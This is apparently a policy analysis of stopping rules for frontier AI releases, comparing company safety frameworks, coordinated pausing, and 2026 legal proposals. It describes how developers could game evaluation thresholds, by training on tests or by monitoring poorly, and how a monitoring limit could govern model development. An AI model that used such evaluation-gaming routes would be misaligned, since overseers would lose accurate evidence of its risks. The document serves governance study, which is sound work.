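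Norwell would have to defend its choice of 1 in 10,000 as the limit. With 10 million customers, up to 1,000 accounts could commit serious misuse without exceeding it, which may be acceptable for fraud but not for help with a biological weapon. For dangers that grave, a developer has to base its threshold on what the model can do in laboratory tests.

### Refusing a release and pausing together

Newman and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed how to set thresholds for the most serious dangers. Companies already use such thresholds, but *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects to companies controlling them. In March 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning level for hacking ability, and that a revised model might reach the critical level within months. Google alone had chosen the threshold,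 would judge whether a model had crossed it and would decide what to do about it.

They want government, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and oversee them, much as independent bodies do for food and medicines. They don't count industry groups as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of their funding. Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. They also want a margin of safety, so if 1 in 10,000 were the highest rate Norwell could tolerate, for example, it might set its stopping line at 1 in 20,000 and need 60,000 accounts without an incident. When a model approaches a threshold, the developer's response plan has to include refusing the release.

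This would do more to strengthen the choice of threshold and decision-maker than any company has done alone. But Newman and colleagues define an intolerable risk as one that would be unacceptable "unless adequately mitigated", so someone still has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI relied on such a judgement when it launched GPT-6 Astra. An independent judge with a published standard would largely solve this problem. Without one, a developer could cross every threshold and still launch.

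In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, considered what should happen at the other companies when one developer finds a dangerous model. They both worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the strongest models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
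3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer works out why the model failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming harder to meet than the one that triggers a pause, with more varied tests, so that a developer can't adjust a model until it just scrapes past the test it failed. They describe four versions of the scheme:

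| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when they can resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | Agreements with the same auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | Law | A regulator |

They think the shared auditor is the most promising version that companies might accept, and they eventually want a legal requirement. They rank the voluntary version, which is closest to current practice, last.

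Under the scheme, other developers would have had to pause similar models when OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. It is hard to say whether that model was "similar", and Alaga and Schuett leave both that definition and the danger threshold to further research. Their scheme is a good account of who should do what after a failure, but a developer or auditor still needs to define failure in numbers.

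They also relay advice that developers shouldn't promise particular release dates, because they may have to pause. Without a date, though, nobody can see a delay. A conditional date like Norwell's leaves room to pause and keeps the plan testable, because customers know that a 1 June release depends on the result and outsiders can see if the date slips.

### Objections to fixed rules

Models change quickly, so a threshold that made sense in one year may be useless the next. For example, a rule that made GPT-2 wait for a near-perfect detector would have become outdated. Alaga and Schuett concede that lawmakers would struggle to write lasting definitions of terms such as "dangerous capabilities".

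But a developer only has to fix a threshold for one stage at a time. It can revise the number between releases, as long as it publishes the new one and its reasons before the next preview begins. It could also tighten the rule during a preview, because an unexpected danger is a good reason to stop even when the count is within the threshold. The plan has to forbid loosening the rule after seeing the data. Drug trials also allow some discretion. Under the FDA draft, a company whose statistical methods let it depart from a rule should say in advance which considerations might lead it to do so. A developer that did the same would have to argue that its reason for departing from the rule was on its list.

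A developer could also game a fixed target by training the model on the tests, defining serious misuse narrowly or admitting only its best-behaved customers. Norwell could even pass by monitoring badly, since misuse it failed to detect wouldn't count against it. The planted accounts guard against this, because poor detection raises the number of accounts needed. Drawing users at random prevents the developer from hand-picking customers. Outsiders should write the list of what counts as misuse, or at least approve it.

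To prevent gaming of laboratory tests, Alaga and Schuett suggest secret questions, long evaluations that involve people, and checks that the released model is the one that passed. The version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators tested, for example, differed from the one OpenAI released. They also worry that a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold up its rivals. Open tests and protection for whistleblowers would make that riskier. Companies could still game the process, but they would have to break a written rule to do it, which gives employees and auditors a violation to report that they would not have under a vague promise.

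The hardest objection to answer is that such a plan puts a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals don't adopt one. Norwell's preview takes at least 30 days, plus time for the panel to decide. Customers might move to a rival that launched without waiting, and the public might be no safer.

The cost to Norwell is probably smaller than it looks, because it can keep selling its previous model and earn something from the preview. A published threshold and an independent panel would also strengthen its case in a dispute with the government like the one over Fable 5. Neither the revenue nor the stronger case would help much if a rival took the market in the meantime.

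Alaga and Schuett expect investors to accept pauses if the leading developers adopt them together, since investors would have few better places to put their money. But competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. To avoid this, they suggest that each company could make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, or that a shared auditor could pass on news of a failed test. They also expect some companies to prefer paying a contractual fine to pausing, unless the fine rises with revenue. A company that never signs would pay nothing, so Alaga and Schuett want governments to require pauses by law.

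## Whether present policies and laws contain such conditions

No company policy or law in force at the end of November 2026 seems to name a preview result that would require a developer to hold or reverse the wider release. Most leading developers have promised to hold back a dangerous model under some conditions, and some governments can force them to. But the promises mostly concern laboratory tests before any release. They usually state their limits in words rather than numbers, and leave the judgement to the company that wants to launch.

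### What the companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish policies for the most severe risks of their models, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of the twelve promise to hold back deployment if their safeguards are inadequate. All twelve policies allow for updates, so the companies can change these promises.

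Microsoft comes close to describing a staged release with a stopping rule. When a model has new or advanced abilities, Microsoft may first share it with trusted users to learn how it performs in use. If the company finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause deployment until its methods improve enough to do so. But Microsoft doesn't specify which findings from the trusted users would trigger a pause, and it decides when such a trial is appropriate.

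Once a model reaches one of the danger thresholds set by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Google releases it only after an internal body accepts the safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level". After release, Google may update the safety case if monitoring of real use shows a need, and the internal body reviews any material change. The process does not oblige Google to withdraw the model.

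Elon Musk's company xAI is unusual in publishing numerical limits for releasing its models. It promises to deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can see what would count as a failure, but the limits are loose. If attempts were independent, someone who put ten forbidden questions to a model right at the limit would get at least one answer about 40 per cent of the time. A model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time on MASK would pass. The biology and chemistry test is also internal to xAI, so nobody else can check the score.

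A threshold can also move without anyone rewriting it. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model might stop meeting the threshold once a rival releases a similar one. OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-2 sizes had the same weakness. OpenAI has since fixed this for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help a model gives novices with what they could get from tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model doesn't make OpenAI's next one look safer. Google DeepMind similarly compares the harm with what would happen without generative AI.

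### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and reduced the danger ratings to two. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a model's ability as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical if it could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

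OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, and OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. The Critical rating has applied to GPT-6 Astra since September 2026, and OpenAI released that model with safeguards it considered sufficient.

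OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept "any residual risks", whatever the Safety Advisory Group recommends. OpenAI also said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Because models are rated against a 2021 baseline, a rival's launch wouldn't change a model's rating, but it could change whether OpenAI releases the model.

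The ailabwatch newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearer than the old one but "underspecified". It objected that OpenAI mostly did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, which left the framework "not much of a commitment" in substance. OpenAI's procedure already contains most of a remedy, because staff are supposed to choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and a score it must reach. If OpenAI published the required scores before each launch, outsiders could compare them with the results in the system card.

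The framework also applies when OpenAI significantly changes how people can use an existing model, for example by allowing fine-tuning. A later stage can therefore trigger a new review, but OpenAI has not said which findings from the earlier stage would decide it.

OpenAI has been revising these rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August 2026, cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing another version of the framework, but OpenAI does not seem to have published one by the end of November.

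OpenAI described a stricter process on 18 November. A model now needs a safety review to move from research in a sandbox to use by staff, and another to move from staff to customers. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. This is the closest the company has come to a gate at every stage, and its holding back of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests the process can work. But OpenAI didn't list the results that would make a model fail a review. It said only that its safety group "may" review the decisions and that a board committee may oversee them.

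### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic used to promise more explicitly to reverse a release. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic had to act if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had. It could first use stopgaps that gave the same protection as the stronger safeguards, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on one subject to a weaker model, as it later did with Fable 5. If those failed, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a weaker one until the safeguards were ready.

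The old policy also required staff to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show a released system was operating within the accepted range of risk. These two provisions came close to Norwell's plan, because Anthropic would have said in advance what evidence it expected and withdrawn the model if it couldn't control the risk. But Anthropic could choose the evidence and the numbers later, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could decide that a stopgap was good enough.

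In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3, which no longer promises to pause development if the company thinks its models are unsafe. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who oversees the policy, said Anthropic had hoped that its one-sided commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which hadn't happened. He argued in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that a company that stopped training while others continued would lose credibility when talking about risks. Anthropic promises to keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

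Holden Karnofsky, who helped create such policies, wrote that the old commitments had put pressure on Anthropic to underplay its models' abilities in internal risk assessments, for little gain in safety. This concern applies to every stopping rule, because if a high score triggers an expensive pause, the people doing the scoring have a reason to find a low one. But it is also an argument for having outsiders do the scoring, as drug companies do, and Anthropic could have made that change while keeping the pause.

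Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepted the logic of the change but found it "disquieting". Anthropic repeatedly said it "cannot" make certain promises alone, and Hashim thought "will not" would be more accurate.

The exception for a substantial lead makes the pause depend on Anthropic's market position as well as on safety. It may rarely apply, because Amodei considers the gaps between the leading American companies small. Yet Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months after it dropped the pledge, and held back new general releases that autumn. A company can evidently halt a release without having promised to, but it can then resume without breaking a promise, so outsiders can't hold it to any particular standard.

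### What governments can stop

Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* describes the US executive order of 2 June 2026 as setting up a framework for voluntary government vetting of the strongest new models. A voluntary review cannot by itself stop a release, but ten days after the order the government used export controls to take Fable 5 offline. Anthropic and OpenAI disliked this case-by-case approach and asked the administration to write down a process.

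The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology chiefs and President Trump signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Signatories could use any of these to catch a bad result, but the government cannot use the Accord to block or reverse a launch.

A mandatory review would not necessarily do better. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, comments on a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate each covered model before release but wouldn't let it block deployment. If the agency missed a deadline, the developer could launch anyway. If the agency could have finished only four evaluations before the deadline, and all eight models that four companies released over ten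 days in November 2026 had needed one, half would have launched without a finished evaluation. This default is the opposite of Norwell's, because missing data would let the release go ahead.

The institute also worried about undefined terms. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents counted. A rule that stops a release after a "critical safety incident" would have the same problem unless it defined the term.

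California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and then "implement" and "comply with" it. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk and how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The law does not set the thresholds or dictate the decision, so in practice it mainly requires disclosure. But a developer that put a stopping rule like Norwell's into its framework would be legally required to follow it.

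Developers have a reason to keep such promises out of the document that the law covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European requirements. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy, and Mowshowitz describes one as for the law and the other as "for real". Separate documents may be easier for regulators to read, but they can leave a company's most demanding promises outside the legal duty to comply.

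New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it could not have governed any release to date. It mainly requires developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents.

The European Union has the broadest formal powers. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a company that doesn't comply. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. If a company offers commitments during talks about a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding, which could give a stopping rule legal force. The Act therefore allows a halt or reversal at any stage, but no preview result automatically leads to one.

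Europe's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to act early if they expect that to change. Each signatory still chooses its own levels and decides what is acceptable, subject to the Commission's powers.

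### Amodei's proposal for a legal block

Amodei had argued in June that the executive order should go further and require tests for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government "block or deter the deployment" of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

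His essay of 30 November set out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new model before they trained it or used it internally, as well as before release, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
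4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor.
5. Regulators could block training or deployment past certain capability thresholds if the developer lacked matching safeguards, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes.

The main defect of the voluntary policies is that a company can waive its own limit, and such a law would prevent that. The embedded evaluators could also provide missing evidence. They might see, for example, whether Anthropic restricted internal use of its new model because of something its staff observed. But Amodei called his principles an "early outline", and a legislature or regulator would still have to choose the thresholds and decide which safeguards match them.

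Mowshowitz supported independent audits but doubted that the first two principles had enough force. He could not see how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not easily game, and he noted that the major laboratories already test their models before release. The important question is what a bad test result would oblige them to do. Amodei's blocking power partly answers that question, provided that the regulator uses it.

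According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that scientists and regulators don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose, so approving models one by one would give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". If they are right, even a precise stopping rule could fail, because the tests would miss the danger. OpenAI's tests did find the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, but we can learn little from that about the problems tests miss, which matter more as models become stronger.

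Others thought the plan was too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said it would let companies get dangerously close to fully automated AI research. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place. Their bill would replace conditions on each release with a general ban, which is simpler to state but requires a definition of superintelligence.

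Some of the criticism concerned Anthropic's motives. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised Amodei's essay but said that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. In the essay, Amodei calls for much broader blocking powers and, as Mowshowitz quotes him, a federal law that is "a floor rather than a ceiling" for the states. Bullock said an easy check would be to write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

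A conservative commentator argued in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that the evaluators would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. A law could address this with independence rules like those the FDA suggests for drug monitoring committees. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, objected that Amodei had not explained who would check the regulator. He also thought that rules suited to companies with many lawyers would let incumbents write the rules. The government's mixed motives in the Fable 5 dispute give some support to his worry about the regulator, though a published threshold would limit a regulator's discretion as well as a developer's.

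The proposal would also bind only American companies. Amodei says their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. A 90-day wait that delayed each new model by the full 90 days would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. The loss would probably be smaller, since other research could continue during the wait, but it could recur with every generation of models.

### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

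On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people's abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared standards. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved.

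The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To give all developers a common scale for comparing models, OpenAI suggested a combination of tests, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. But perplexity measures general ability rather than danger, and OpenAI gave no score at which developers would have to stop.

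OpenAI also did not name an enforcer. It argued that common standards would let a developer be cautious without falling behind competitors, and cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own September pause. Kaplan described the same problem when Anthropic dropped its pledge, so both companies now say they need rules that also bind their rivals.

### The rules against a testable plan

The table compares the main rules and proposals with parts of a testable plan. It omits the June order and the Accord, which are voluntary, and Anthropic's policy, whose promise to pause depends on the company's lead. None of the listed rules seems to set a minimum number of users or minimum length for a preview. Magic, a small developer, comes close to Norwell's default of waiting. It promises to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its danger tests are ready.

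| Rule or proposal | Measure | Limit | Evidence from early use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Dangerous abilities, safeguards | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | Review at each stage, no named result | Chief executive or delegate |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Dangerous abilities, safeguards | "Acceptable" risk | May lead to a new safety case | Internal body |
| Microsoft's framework | Dangerous abilities, safeguards | "Medium" risk | Trusted-user trial where appropriate | Microsoft |
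| xAI's framework | Forbidden answers, dishonesty | Below 1 in 20, below 1 in 2 | None named | xAI |
| California's SB 53 | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer | None named | Developer |
| EU Code and AI Act | Measurable levels of risk | Chosen by the signatory | No named result | Signatory, with Commission powers |
| Amodei's proposal | Abilities compared with safeguards | Not yet set | Incidents, evaluators' findings | Regulator |
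| OpenAI's proposal | Ability to monitor the model | Not yet set | None named | Not stated |
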